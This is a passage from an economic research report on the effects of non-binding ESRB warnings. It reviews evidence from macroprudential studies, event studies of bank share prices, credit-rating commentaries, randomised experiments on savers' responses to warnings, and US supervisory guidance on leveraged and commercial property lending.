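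The average also combines measures with very different effects. In studies that estimated the effects of several measures together, limits on repayments relative to income lowered credit growth by 0.32 standard deviations, or about 1.9 points on the same scale, while loan-to-value caps lowered it by 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.3 points. Fell's overall averages come from studies that recorded only whether a regulator had tightened, so mild limits such as Croatia's new ones would count as much as severe ones.

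If a warning raises the chance of tightening by 19 percentage points, it lowers expected credit growth by about 0.04 points when the tightening is an average measure and by about 0.36 points when it is a repayment limit. The effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure, which an ESRB warning leaves to the country.

Fell pointed out that capital buffers shouldn't be judged by credit growth, because their main purpose is to help banks survive losses. Döme and Sigmund estimated that the Basel guide, had it existed, would have required EU banks to hold about €287 billion more capital by the end of 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. The comparison somewhat overstates the buffer's benefit, because banks might have met part of the requirement with capital they already held, and spare capital in one bank doesn't cover losses in another.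 Still, it suggests that buffers can be worth having even if they barely slow lending.

Banks can also comply with a rule while leaving much of the risk in place. Koetter, Noth and Wöbbeking (2025), in *Contractionary macroprudential policy, collateral valuation, and risk-shifting in EU banking*, examined 2.4 million mortgages issued between 2008 and 2020. After countries tightened their loan-to-value limits, total lending fell by 21% on average. On the loans they still made, banks met the limits by valuing homes more generously instead of making the loans smaller. Koetter and colleagues checked this using earthquakes, which change home values for reasons unrelated to lending rules, and again found inflated valuations after limits tightened.

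The 21% figure should be read with caution because it reverses the result in the first version of the same study, released nine months earlier. In that version, Koetter and colleagues used difference-in-differences on about a million mortgages that banks had bundled into securities, covering the four months on either side of 11 rule changes in four countries. They found that the volume of new lending rose by about 9%. Six of the 11 changes were the one-point Dutch cuts, yet the average new loan fell by 11.5 points relative to the home's value. That is far more than a one-point cut requires, so something else probably contributed. The finding on valuations is more reliable because it appears in both versions. In the first, banks valued homes almost 12% higher after the limits tightened.

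Generous valuations can remove much of the protection that a loan-to-value cap provides. With an 80% cap, the buyer of a €400,000 flat can borrow €320,000. If the bank values the flat at €425,000, it can lend €340,000 and still report a ratio of 80%. If prices then fell by 15%, the flat would be worth €340,000, the same as the loan. Had the bank valued the flat at €400,000, the buyer would still have €20,000 in equity.

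## Market prices and credit ratings after official warnings

National regulators took months or years to respond to ESRB warnings, but investors can react within minutes. Nobody appears to have published an event study of ESRB warnings, so the evidence comes from similar announcements, such as central banks' financial stability reports, new capital rules and an official list of important banks.

### How an event study works

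An event study compares an asset's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had anyway. The researcher estimates the expected return from the asset's past relationship with the market. Bluwstein and Patozi (2024), in *The effects of macroprudential policy announcements on systemic risk*, did this for the six largest listed UK banks, using about a year of daily returns that ended two days before each announcement. The abnormal return on day t is

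AR(t) = R(t) − [α + β × M(t)]

where R(t) is the bank's return and M(t) is the market's. β measures how strongly the bank's shares usually move with the market, and α is the bank's usual return on a day when the market is flat. Bluwstein and Patozi removed the six banks from their market index, since the index would otherwise have absorbed part of the reaction they wanted to measure.

News can leak early or take time to sink in, so they added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after it. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return:

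CAR = AR(−1) + AR(0) + AR(1)

Suppose that a bank has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and that a warning comes out on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.5% | −1.3% |
| 1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.4% |

The bank's daily returns add up to −3.1%. The market explains 1.2 points of that fall, which leaves a cumulative abnormal return of −1.9%.

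This may still be noise. If the bank's daily abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation over three days is √3 × 1%, or about 1.7%. A move of at least 1.9% in either direction would then occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Averaging over several banks makes a reaction easier to detect, but the benefit is smaller when their share prices move together, as those of banks in one country tend to. If six banks' shares fell by an average of 1.9% and their abnormal returns were independent, the fall would be 2.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a reaction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the returns, the same fall would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

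### Reports, speeches and their tone

The broadest evidence on official statements about financial stability comes from central banks. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2010), in *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication*, collected 357 financial stability reports and 720 speeches or interviews by central bank governors, covering 36 countries from 1996 to September 2009. A financial stability report is a central bank's regular review of dangers to the financial system, usually produced twice a year.

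Software scored each text by counting words it classed as optimistic or pessimistic. Born and colleagues labelled the top third of texts optimistic and the bottom third pessimistic, then tested whether shares in the country's financial firms rose after optimistic texts and fell after pessimistic ones.

| Message | Share prices | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic report | Rose, by as much as 2.9% after 45 trading days | Fell somewhat at first |
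| Pessimistic report | Fell slightly, mainly in the first days | Little change |
| Optimistic speech | Rose after a delay | Rose |
| Pessimistic speech | No effect on average | Rose |

About 60% of the reports with a clear tone preceded a move in the expected direction. The average effect was 0.32% on the day of release and grew to about 2% over 25 trading days.

If investors were simply learning from the report, I'd expect most of the reaction on the day of release, but only about a sixth came that day.

 

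Born and colleagues thought that the reports gradually brought investors' views into line with one another. But a lot of other news arrives in five weeks. Optimistic reports also tended to come out when markets were calm, so part of the later gain may come from a boom that would have continued anyway. The study's model allowed for recent market trends, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

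The estimate also shrank in a later version of the study, to an effect of "more than 1%" over the following month, according to *Central bank communication on financial stability*, a 2026 ESRB working paper by Martin, Nagy Mohácsi and colleagues. The final version, *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* by Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014), found that optimistic reports raised share prices but pessimistic ones had no comparable effect. The finding on pessimistic reports is more relevant to the ESRB, because all its warnings are pessimistic.

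The difference may be partly because pessimistic reports usually followed periods of high volatility. Investors had probably noticed the trouble by then, and larger daily price swings make any reaction harder to detect.

The financial crisis changed the pattern. From September 2007, reports had no systematic effect on share prices, while optimistic speeches raised them and pessimistic ones lowered them. An ESRB warning contains formal analysis, like a report, but the board can issue it at any time, like a speech. This evidence suggests that a housing warning published in a calm market would barely move bank shares, and that the general warning of September 2022 was more likely to move them.

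The ESRB's lack of binding powers may matter less to investors than to regulators. Born and colleagues found no major difference between central banks with a formal role in financial supervision and those without one. If investors listen to a central bank because its analysis is good, they could listen to the ESRB for the same reason.

Investors may also anticipate what the reports will say. *Have FSRs got news for you?* (Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019) found no abnormal returns, on average, for 73 UK-listed banks and other financial firms after the Bank of England published its financial stability reports. Both the tone of the reports and the policies in them were predictable, which is a plausible explanation for the lack of a reaction, although the average could hide gains after optimistic reports and losses after pessimistic ones.

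### When the tone is always gloomy

Counting words is a crude way to measure tone, because "house prices rose" is good news after a crash but bad news in a bubble. Martin and colleagues instead used a large language model to measure the tone of report summaries from the ECB and eight central banks in and around Central Europe.

The model assigned each sentence a topic and a score, using the preceding sentence as context. The score was 1 for strong or growing concern, −1 for weak or fading concern and 0 for a neutral statement. The researchers then averaged the scores across all the sentences in a summary. A summary with 40 sentences, of which 18 scored 1, six scored −1 and the rest scored 0, would average (18 − 6)/40, or 0.3.

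Central banks mostly emphasised risks, and the ECB's overall tone was negative throughout the two decades. In a shorter account of the work, Martin, Nagy Mohacsi and Klacso cautioned that if officials always sound worried, investors may ignore them when the danger is real, but they found no clear evidence that this had happened. The ESRB has issued only five rounds of public warnings since 2011, so it is less exposed to this problem, and a rare warning may attract more attention than another gloomy report.

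The same work offers a little evidence on whether central banks' statements coincide with policy action. In Czechia and Slovakia, growing concern about household debt and housing coincided with tighter mortgage limits. There was no clear link in Hungary. Austria introduced its limits when its central bank's tone on housing was neutral, which is consistent with outside pressure, such as the ESRB's recommendation, playing a part. But Martin and colleagues reached these conclusions by inspecting charts, and a neutral summary doesn't rule out private concern at the central bank.

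Austria before the financial crisis is another example of why an outside view can be useful. Its central bank sounded much less worried than the central banks of neighbouring countries, even though Austrian banks owned many of the banks in those countries.

### Announcements that impose costs

A new capital rule that investors didn't expect should produce a larger market reaction than a warning, because the rule affects a bank's profits directly. A warning can affect profits only by changing what investors, customers or regulators do.

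Bluwstein and Patozi examined 44 announcements of macroprudential policy that applied to UK banks between 2009 and 2019. On 19 of the dates, the banks' shares or the price of insuring their debt against default moved significantly. Other important news came out on 11 of those dates. On 19 January 2009, for example, the UK regulator made a statement on capital requirements, but Royal Bank of Scotland also announced record losses and its shares fell by more than 67%.

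That left eight announcements, or 18% of the total. Bank shares fell after seven of them, by 2.1% to 4.3% over three days. They rose by 1.7% after an announcement in October 2014 about the leverage ratio, a limit on banks' borrowing, presumably because investors had feared something stricter. One of the eight dates still had other relevant news, the results of a European stress test of banks.

The falls can't be fairly compared with the much smaller 0.32% reaction to central bank reports, because Bluwstein and Patozi selected announcements that had produced a significant reaction, while Born and colleagues averaged over all the reports with a clear tone. Binding rules can clearly move prices, but most of the announcements (the other 36) produced either no detectable reaction on the day or one that other news could explain.

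Bluwstein and Patozi cited a 2018 study in which Bruno and colleagues found no strong market reaction to policies that investors did not see as binding. This suggests that markets would react weakly to ESRB warnings, unless investors expect binding rules to follow.

Bank shares can fall after a warning even if the financial system becomes safer, because shareholders may dislike paying for extra safety that benefits everyone else. Bluwstein and Patozi found that unexpectedly tight announcements lowered a broad index of financial stress for several months. An event study can therefore show that a warning surprised investors, but the direction of the share price doesn't show whether the financial system became safer.

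Official lists complicate matters further, because being named can have advantages. On 25 April 2016, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, published its first list of banks that were important to their national economies. Supervisors could require these banks to hold extra capital of up to 2% of their risk exposure. In *On Becoming an O-SII (“Other Systemically Important Institution”)*, Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues (2019) studied the 54 banks on the list with suitable share-price data.

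The banks' shares fell at first and the cost of insuring their debt rose, but both moves reversed within days. Andrieș and colleagues thought investors focused first on the cost of tighter regulation, then on the chance that governments would rescue banks they had called important. On the first day, shares fell more at banks that supervisors had chosen by judgement rather than by formula. Investors could not easily have predicted those choices, so the larger fall suggests that the list gave them new information.

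All 54 banks received the news on the same day, so anything else that happened that day could have affected the results. The parallel with ESRB warnings is also loose. A warning about a country's housing market does not name any bank or imply a rescue, so neither of the reasons that Andrieș and colleagues gave for the price moves applies.

### Why the ESRB's warnings are hard to test

Many officials know about an ESRB warning days or months before the ESRB publishes it. If the news leaked gradually, investors would have little left to react to on the day of publication.

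Any drift in prices between a warning's adoption and its publication would be hard to detect. Even the shortest gap for a housing warning, 67 days, contains about 47 trading days. If the abnormal returns on a country's bank shares have a daily standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation over that period is about 7%. An abnormal fall would have to exceed 13% to be statistically significant.

Even without leaks, the main points of a housing warning were often familiar. In March 2016, eight months before the ESRB published its warning about Swedish housing, the credit rating agency Moody's identified Sweden as the most at risk of an asset bubble among three countries with negative interest rates, according to The Global Treasurer's *Sweden’s negative rates policy ‘risks asset bubble’* (2016). The ESRB report that accompanied the 2016 warnings included an annex on other organisations' assessments.

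Other news is a problem in several rounds:

| Published | What else happened |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2016 | Mario Draghi, who headed both the ESRB and the ECB, presented the warnings to a committee of the European Parliament |
| 11 February 2022 | The ESRB also published recommendations to Germany and Austria |
| 29 September 2022 | The UK government bond market was in crisis, and the Bank of England had begun emergency purchases the day before |
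| 7 July 2026 | The Bank of England and the European supervisory authorities also published documents on the risks of frontier AI |

At the 2016 hearing, which Delano's *Lux warned over vulnerable property market* reported, anything Draghi said about interest rates could also have moved bank shares, which makes the effect of a warning hard to isolate. In 2022, the crisis in UK bonds began the day after the ESRB adopted its warning and was still under way when the ESRB published it, so no window around either date would separate the effect of the warning from that of the crisis.

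The ESRB's AI warning overlapped with more official publications than the other warnings did. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* covered the ESRB and Bank of England publications together, and A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026) noted the European supervisory authorities' publication. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reported the warning alongside an ECB letter to large banks.

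Minute-by-minute prices might show how markets reacted to the AI warning. Sweden's central bank published its notice of the warning, *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (Sveriges Riksbank, 2026), at 11:30 a.m. Central European Summer Time, according to its time stamp. European markets were open, so a researcher could compare prices just before and just after. This would work only if the other publications came out at different times.

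For the housing warnings, a better approach would be a difference-in-differences comparison of bank shares in warned and unwarned countries. This would remove the effect of a remark by Draghi about interest rates if the remark moved all European bank shares equally. The method can't be used for the 2022 and 2026 warnings because they covered the whole EU.

The effect might still be too small to detect. If a warning raises investors' estimate of the chance of a housing crash from 10% to 12%, and a crash would cut the value of bank shares by 40%, the shares should fall by about 0.8%. That two-percentage-point rise is a substantial change in beliefs about a risk that the ESRB itself described as medium-term.

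The warnings to 18 countries were published on only three dates. If each country's bank shares had a daily standard deviation of 1% and moved independently, the smallest average effect a one-day test could reliably detect would be about 0.7%. If abnormal returns on the same date had a correlation of 0.3, that threshold would rise to about 1.1%. The test would usually fail to detect a reaction of 0.32%, the size of the one that followed central bank reports.

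Share prices are also unavailable for many of the relevant banks. Germany's largest mortgage lenders are not listed on the stock market, according to *Macroprudential Measures Credit Positive for German, Austrian Banks* (2022), a commentary by the rating agency Fitch that EU Reporter republished. An event study of German bank shares would therefore miss much of the mortgage market that the ESRB was worried about.

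### What the rating agencies did

Credit ratings cover some lenders that have no traded shares. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies also publish outlooks, which indicate how a rating may change, and commentaries, which do not formally change a rating or outlook.

There appears to be no systematic study of credit ratings after ESRB warnings, and no clear case of an agency attributing a rating change to a warning. Agencies have mentioned the ESRB in commentaries, mostly when assessing how governments responded to it.

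The clearest example is from March 2022, when Fitch said the measures that Germany and Austria had proposed after the ESRB's intervention were "credit positive", meaning good for the banks' ability to repay, but not by enough to change any ratings. Fitch expected Austria's lending limits to restrain mortgages more than higher capital requirements would, and doubted that Germany's buffers would slow lending much.

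Fitch approved of the policy response but was concerned about the risk. It expected German house prices to rise by at least another 7% in 2022, after a 13% rise the year before, and thought the ESRB might issue further recommendations if mortgage lending didn't slow. Fitch was therefore using the ESRB's position as a clue to future regulation. A body whose recommendations aren't binding can influence investors in this way even when it tells them nothing new about housing.

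Scope Ratings, a European agency, was more critical. Five days after the ESRB published its recommendations, Scope analyst Acar cited them in *Germany* (2022) to argue that the country had chosen the wrong tool. Acar wrote that extra capital would help banks absorb losses, but limits on risky mortgages could prevent them. Acar wanted Germany to act immediately instead of waiting until mid-2023 for better data.

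Scope Ratings said in a separate commentary that it had "consistently called for macroprudential measures in Germany", so it probably didn't get this opinion from the ESRB. The ESRB's recommendation gave more authority to an argument Scope was already making, much as it might for a regulator who already wanted to tighten.

Rating decisions that closely follow a warning may have other causes. On 23 October 2019, exactly a month after the ESRB published its warning about German housing, Moody's (2019) lowered the outlook for a number of German banks from stable to negative and lowered its assessment of the conditions in which German banks operate. The Moody's analyst Bernhard Held attributed the decisions to weak profitability, low interest rates and a slowing economy.

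In May 2019, Germany's financial stability committee recommended a countercyclical buffer of 0.25%, and Moody's called the plan credit positive in a text that Digital Finance Analytics reposted. The ESRB adopted its warning a month later, so Moody's was responding to a national capital requirement rather than to the warning. Germany had also begun to tighten before the warning, although the pandemic arrived before the buffer was due to take effect in July 2020.

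Property risk can affect ratings once losses become likely. During Sweden's later property crisis, Moody's lowered its outlook for Svenska Handelsbanken to negative because of the bank's large exposure to real estate, 29% of its loans, according to Bloomberg's *Swedish Real Estate Woes Pile Rating Pressure on Handelsbanken*. Moody's was reacting to existing stress, whereas the ESRB's 2016 warning about Swedish housing concerned dangers that might take years to develop.

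A warning could also leave ratings unchanged if it prompts a regulator to raise capital requirements. The risk behind the warning makes a bank less creditworthy, but the higher requirements make it safer, and the two effects may cancel out. To detect a warning's effect, researchers would need to record outlooks and commentaries as well as ratings, and compare banks in warned countries with similar banks elsewhere. They would also need to read the agencies' stated reasons, or they would mistake the German decisions of October 2019 for a response to the ESRB.

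## Randomised experiments on responses to a central bank's warning

Researchers can choose at random which savers read a warning, though they can't randomise which countries the ESRB warns. Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl (2021), in *Toothless tiger with claws?*, did this with a central bank's warning about financial stability. Random assignment should have made the people who read it and those who didn't alike on average in every other way, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling noise would be due to the warning.

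Reading the non-binding warning made people think a financial crisis was more likely. It also made them want fewer risky assets and put a smaller fraction of their savings in riskier banks.

Experiments like this can also detect much smaller effects than studies of countries. A simple comparison of warned and unwarned countries could reliably detect only effects of about 50 percentage points or more. With 1,000 people in each group, the same comparison could detect an effect of about 6 points.

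There are few such experiments. In *What should we say, when we talk about financial stability*, Jansen (2025), an economist at the Dutch central bank, described the work of Beutel and colleagues as an exception in a literature that has paid little attention to the general public.

### From a warning to a portfolio

Beutel and colleagues traced the lower demand for risky assets to a fall in the expected Sharpe ratio, which measures how much extra return an investor expects for each unit of risk:

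Sharpe ratio = (expected return − safe return) / volatility

The ratio fell because people expected lower returns and also saw a greater risk of large losses. A standard formula from the economist Robert Merton shows how much this could matter. It sets the share of savings to hold in stocks at (expected return − safe return) / (γ × volatility²), where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose that γ is 2 and that a warning makes a saver slightly gloomier:

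| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return on stocks | 6% | 5% |
| Safe return | 2% | 2% |
| Volatility | 20% | 22% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Share of savings in stocks | 50% | 31% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that small changes in beliefs can justify a large change in a portfolio. The lower return alone would cut the share to 38%, and the higher volatility alone to 41%.

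People don't necessarily invest by formula, but in a separate experiment, Beutel and Michael Weber found that people's choices in a hypothetical portfolio were consistent with Merton's model, given their beliefs. Those beliefs were flawed because people overreacted to information when they forecast returns.

A warning could also make people nervous, so that they take less risk even if their forecasts don't change. The fall in expected returns is evidence against this as the whole explanation. Nervousness may still explain part of the effect, because randomising the warning doesn't randomise the beliefs that follow from it. The experiment shows that the warning changed both beliefs and choices, but concluding that the change in beliefs caused the change in choices requires further assumptions.

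Some participants may also have given cautious answers because they guessed the researchers expected them to. Moving real savings takes more effort than answering a survey, so the effect on actual portfolios could be smaller.

Even a real shift out of stocks wouldn't necessarily make the financial system safer, because a saver who sells shares passes the risk to the buyer. A household that decides to borrow less for a home, however, reduces total debt. The ESRB's housing warnings are mainly about debt, so an experiment on borrowing would be more relevant to them than one on investments.

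### Savers who leave weaker banks

Depositors' shift away from riskier banks could give those banks a reason to become safer. But a bank that loses deposits quickly may have to sell assets at a loss, and the warning could then help to start a crisis.

The best evidence on how much money might move comes from a survey experiment about Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a US bank that failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors. The experiment, reported in *Keep calm and bank on*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, tested how news of the failure affected customers of other banks. About 6,000 US households took part, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Researchers find regulator communication may ease bank runs* (2023).

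People who received information about SVB became more likely to withdraw deposits. They thought bank failures were more likely, and they expected to lose more of their money if their bank failed. Multiplying the perceived chance of failure by the expected loss in a failure gives the overall expected loss. If the first rises from 5% to 8% and the second from 10% to 15%, the overall expected loss more than doubles, from 0.5% to 1.2% of the deposit.

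ProMarket's *Panic Driven Bank Runs and Public Communication* (2023) reports that the researchers also asked people how they would rearrange their money, and estimated that the news would reduce deposits by about 2.5%. Only about a third of households had heard of SVB's collapse, so the predicted outflow from US banks was about 0.8%. The actual outflow between 8 and 15 March 2023 was 0.7%.

The close match is encouraging but may be partly luck. The actual outflow included companies' money, while the survey covered only households. The survey also ran from 28 April to 6 May, according to its registry entry, *Bank runs and public communication*. First Republic, another large US bank, failed on 1 May, so respondents may have been more nervous than usual.

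An ESRB housing warning should move much less money than this. It concerns a distant danger and names no banks, so savers would have to work out which ones are weak. Far fewer people would hear about it. If 2% of savers heard about it and reacted as strongly as people did to the news about SVB, banks would lose about 0.05% of their deposits. Even if all the withdrawals came from weak banks holding a tenth of the country's deposits, those banks would lose only 0.5% of their deposits.

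This calculation would be too optimistic if savers who follow financial news have unusually large deposits, or if the first withdrawals frighten other people into withdrawing too. In the SVB experiment, people planned to move most of the money they would withdraw to other banks or into cash, and to spend little of it. The banking system would therefore keep much of the money, but this would do little to help the bank that lost it.

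Authorities can probably limit the damage by reminding people about deposit insurance, which covers up to €100,000 per depositor at each bank in the EU. In the SVB experiment, information about the equivalent US scheme reassured depositors. A reminder shouldn't undo a warning's effect on stock holdings, because the insurance doesn't cover stocks.

### Bad news for people who hadn't noticed

In *What moves households’ expectations during a crisis?*, Metiu and Stockerl (2024) report a later experiment, run during an actual crisis. They used a representative survey of German households from 14 to 21 April 2020, shortly after the pandemic reached Germany. Participants gave their expectations, read a randomly chosen piece of information and then gave their expectations again.

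| Information | Main responses |
|---|---|
| Experts predict a deep recession | Lower and more uncertain expectations for economic growth and for their own income |
| Experts' forecasts are highly uncertain | Lower expected economic growth and less willingness to buy cars and other big items |
| The ECB or the government has announced support measures | Lower and more uncertain expected economic growth and less willingness to buy durable goods |

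The third result is surprising, since the measures were meant to help. Metiu and Stockerl concluded that people took the announcements as a sign of how bad things were. But people who read about the measures became less pessimistic about growth than people who read the experts' recession forecast, so the measures themselves may have reassured them somewhat. If a country announces a new capital buffer after an ESRB warning, households might similarly see the buffer as more bad news.

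None of this information had much effect on expectations for stock or house prices. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which a warning lowered expected returns. One possible reason is that the German stock market had just lost about 40% of its value, so many people may have thought prices already reflected the bad news. Another is that a recession forecast gives no direct information about share prices, so people had to work out the connection themselves.

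About half of the participants had lost income or money because of the pandemic. They were more pessimistic to begin with, and the experts' views didn't significantly change their expectations. Most of the response came from people who had been less affected or had followed the news less closely. This suggests that a warning most influences people who haven't yet noticed the danger, and that it should come early.

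A theoretical model by Beutel and Ehsan Azarmsa (2026) supports early warnings for a different reason. In the model, public statements work better near the start of a boom, before investors become too attached to their optimism. But in the same model, publishing a statement that investors interpret in very different ways can increase their disagreement and leave them worse off overall.

### House prices and the need to explain

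Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment on an official warning about house prices. The closest is a study of interest rates by Carola Binder, Pei Kuang and Li Tang, *Central Bank Communication and House Price Expectations*. In online surveys, they found that information about interest rates had little effect on the house prices US consumers expected on average, because people disagreed about how the two were related. The effect was much larger when the researchers also explained how interest rates affect house prices through the cost of a mortgage. Audio and video had effects beyond those of text.

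The ESRB's housing warnings refer to "medium-term vulnerabilities", a phrase that leaves even more for the reader to work out. A household might respond more to being told that a 15% fall in house prices could leave it owing more than its home is worth.

### Whether people end up better informed

A warning can change people's beliefs without making them more accurate. In *Can Information Shape Macroeconomic Disaster Risk Perception and Stimulate Investment?*, Corgnet, Cornand and Gandré (2025) told participants how often economic disasters had happened. Both experts and laypeople then lowered their estimates and put more of their money into a risky asset, according to *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions*, a summary by the French business school emlyon.

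If people already overestimate the risk of a crisis, a warning could make their beliefs less accurate. Suppose the true chance of a crisis this year has risen from 3% to 6%, but savers think it is 10%. A warning that the risk has risen would be correct, but if it raised their estimate to 12%, it would leave them further from the truth. The ESRB could reduce this problem by including a probability estimate, though a reliable one would be hard to produce.

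Corgnet and colleagues also found that participants didn't respond to how precise the information was, but laypeople did respond to how salient it was. Savers may therefore respond too strongly to a vivid example in a warning and only slightly to its qualifications.

The effect of a false alarm may also be hard to reverse. In a 2026 working paper, Beutel and Stockerl found that households changed their portfolios when they came to see extreme risks as more likely, but not when they came to see them as less likely. The evidence conflicts, however, because Corgnet and colleagues' participants did take more risk after good news. If Beutel and Stockerl are right, savers who sell their stocks after a warning may not buy them back when the danger passes.

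### Persistence and trust

There is little evidence on how long these effects last. Metiu and Stockerl surveyed people again a month later and found that those who had read about the support measures expected higher inflation. This shows that a short text can affect expectations weeks later, but not that a warning about a financial crisis would. The experiment also tested several messages and many outcomes, so one significant result could be due to chance.

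An ESRB housing warning needs to have an effect for years, since the danger may take that long to develop. Researchers could test for a lasting effect by linking participants' answers to their bank records, with permission, and checking whether those who read the warning had moved money a year later.

The effect of a statement seems to depend on who makes it. In the SVB experiment, statements by the Federal Reserve about the stability of banks reassured depositors, while statements by political leaders influenced mainly their own voters. This suggests that a central bank's warning would persuade a broader range of people than a finance minister's. However, the experiment tested reassurance, and people may judge warnings differently. A politician has less to gain from warning of a crisis than from saying that everything is fine, so the warning might be more believable.

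### Readers outside an experiment

Participants in these experiments read the message because the researchers showed it to them. Jansen expected serious difficulty in reaching the public with messages about financial stability, as there has been with messages about interest rates. In a Dutch survey that Jansen cited, only 36% of respondents correctly said that financial stability was a responsibility of supervisors. The ESRB is probably even less familiar, because it has no customers and doesn't set interest rates.

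If a warning led its readers to cut the share of their savings in stocks by 5 percentage points, but only 2% of savers read it, the average share would fall by 0.1 percentage points. Jansen noted that controlled experiments also provide most of the evidence that central banks can change the public's inflation expectations, and that the effect is less certain outside experiments. Jansen therefore thought that central banks should talk to the public about financial stability mainly to build trust and account for their actions, rather than to make policy more effective.

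The experiments provide even less evidence about regulators, whom the ESRB is trying to persuade. A regulator may need a new law or a minister's consent to act on a warning, whereas a saver can act independently within minutes. In the German experiment, the people who already knew most about the crisis responded least, so regulators, who know their own housing markets well, may also respond little. However, the experts in Corgnet and colleagues' study did revise their beliefs, so people with expertise can still respond to new information.

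## Non-binding supervisory guidance and what banks did with it

The ESRB is not allowed to write to banks, but bank supervisors often do, and much of what they send has no legal force. This supervisory guidance tells banks how the supervisor would like them to manage a risk. A bank that ignores it breaks no law, but the same officials rate the bank's management and can require it to hold more capital. They have a backstop power, meaning a binding power that an authority can use if someone ignores its non-binding request.

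Economists have studied three such requests in detail: US guidance on commercial property loans (2006), US guidance on loans to indebted companies (2013) and the ECB's request that banks withhold dividends (2020). ESRB warnings are backed by weaker powers, so they would probably achieve less. The cases are still useful because some lenders faced a greater threat than others, which helps to separate the effect of the request itself from the effect of the threat.

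### Loans to indebted companies

A leveraged loan goes to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on these loans. The regulators wrote that debt above six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) would raise concerns in most industries.

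Supervisors backed the standards through bank examinations. According to White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, a bank that made a loan outside the standards risked criticism from examiners and possibly a lower rating, even if it planned to sell the whole loan to other investors.

Banks did not respond much at first. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) finds that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it. They did so in November 2014, almost 20 months after the guidance, by publishing a list of frequently asked questions. Supervisors' records of large corporate loans show a notable drop in the share of speculative-grade term loans at regulated banks only after this clarification.

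The regulators had the same powers in 2013 as in 2014, so those powers alone were not enough. Perhaps banks couldn't tell which loans examiners would object to until the regulators spelled it out. But issuing a second document also suggests that regulators are serious, and by then examiners had had more than a year to raise the matter with each bank. The timing can't separate the effect of clearer wording from that of repeated contact.

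All the banks could read the same text, so the stronger response at closely supervised banks suggests that monitoring matters. But those banks were also the largest, and large banks may respond more for other reasons, such as having more to lose from a public dispute with their regulator.

### Where the loans went

As banks cut back, leveraged lending moved to nonbanks (lenders, such as investment funds, that don't take deposits). Kim and colleagues found no sign that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending.

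Suppose banks make $100 billion less in leveraged loans, and nonbanks make $80 billion more, borrowing half of that from banks. Total leveraged lending falls by only $20 billion, and banks' exposure falls by $60 billion instead of $100 billion. The banks are still safer, because the nonbanks' own investors take the first losses, but supervisors know less about the companies that owe the money.

In December 2025 the OCC and FDIC (2025) withdrew the guidance, partly because they said it had pushed leveraged lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter". Their account agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings, but it isn't strong evidence on its own, because the agencies were justifying a decision to deregulate, gave no figures and did not discuss other reasons why nonbanks might have grown.

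Banks lent more to companies after the guidance was withdrawn, but the figures can't show how much lending came back to them because of the withdrawal. In the first quarter of 2026, lending by private credit firms, which are nonbanks that lend directly to companies, shrank by 14%. Bank lending to companies rose by 12.7%, the fastest growth since 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Win More Business as Private Debt Shrinks* (2026). Fears of loan losses had also made it more expensive for private credit firms to raise money, and banks were benefiting from other deregulation.

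A better test would compare banks whose main supervisor had dropped the guidance with banks whose main supervisor had not. White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* pointed out that the Federal Reserve did not withdraw at the same time, which makes this comparison possible. It would be imperfect, because the Federal Reserve also oversees the parent companies of banks that the other two agencies supervise.

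The links between banks and nonbanks have meanwhile become a concern too. Bank lending to private credit has grown over the past decade, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report that Volkova (2026) covered in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve was questioning Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks about their private-credit loans, including how they valued them and how good the collateral was, as DiMauro (2026) reported in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*. Supervisors can thus regain some information about the lending that left the banks, but mainly by asking the banks that finance it.

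### A threshold for property loans

The 2006 guidance on commercial real estate is easier to study because it included numerical thresholds. Regulators published a draft in January 2006 and the final text, *Concentrations in Commercial Real Estate Lending, Sound Risk Management Practices* (OCC and Federal Reserve, 2006), in December. Under the draft, a bank would face closer oversight, and possibly higher capital requirements, if its commercial property loans exceeded 300% of its capital or its construction and land loans exceeded 100%.

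Banks complained that the thresholds were too low. The regulators kept the 300% threshold but applied it only to banks whose property lending had also grown by more than 50% in three years. The change helped few banks, since only 17% of those above the 300% threshold had increased their property lending more slowly than that.

Bassett and Marsh (2014), in *Assessing Targeted Macroprudential Financial Regulation*, used the quarterly reports that US commercial banks filed from 1991 to 2011. Their main analysis covered 2,837 banks. They compared banks above and below the thresholds, before and after the guidance, and adjusted for loan losses, profitability and local economic conditions. The table shows the change in quarterly loan growth at banks above the threshold, relative to other banks, in percentage points.

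| Type of loan | Draft period (2006) | After the final text (2007–2011) |
|---|---|---|
| All commercial property | −0.6 | −1.2 |
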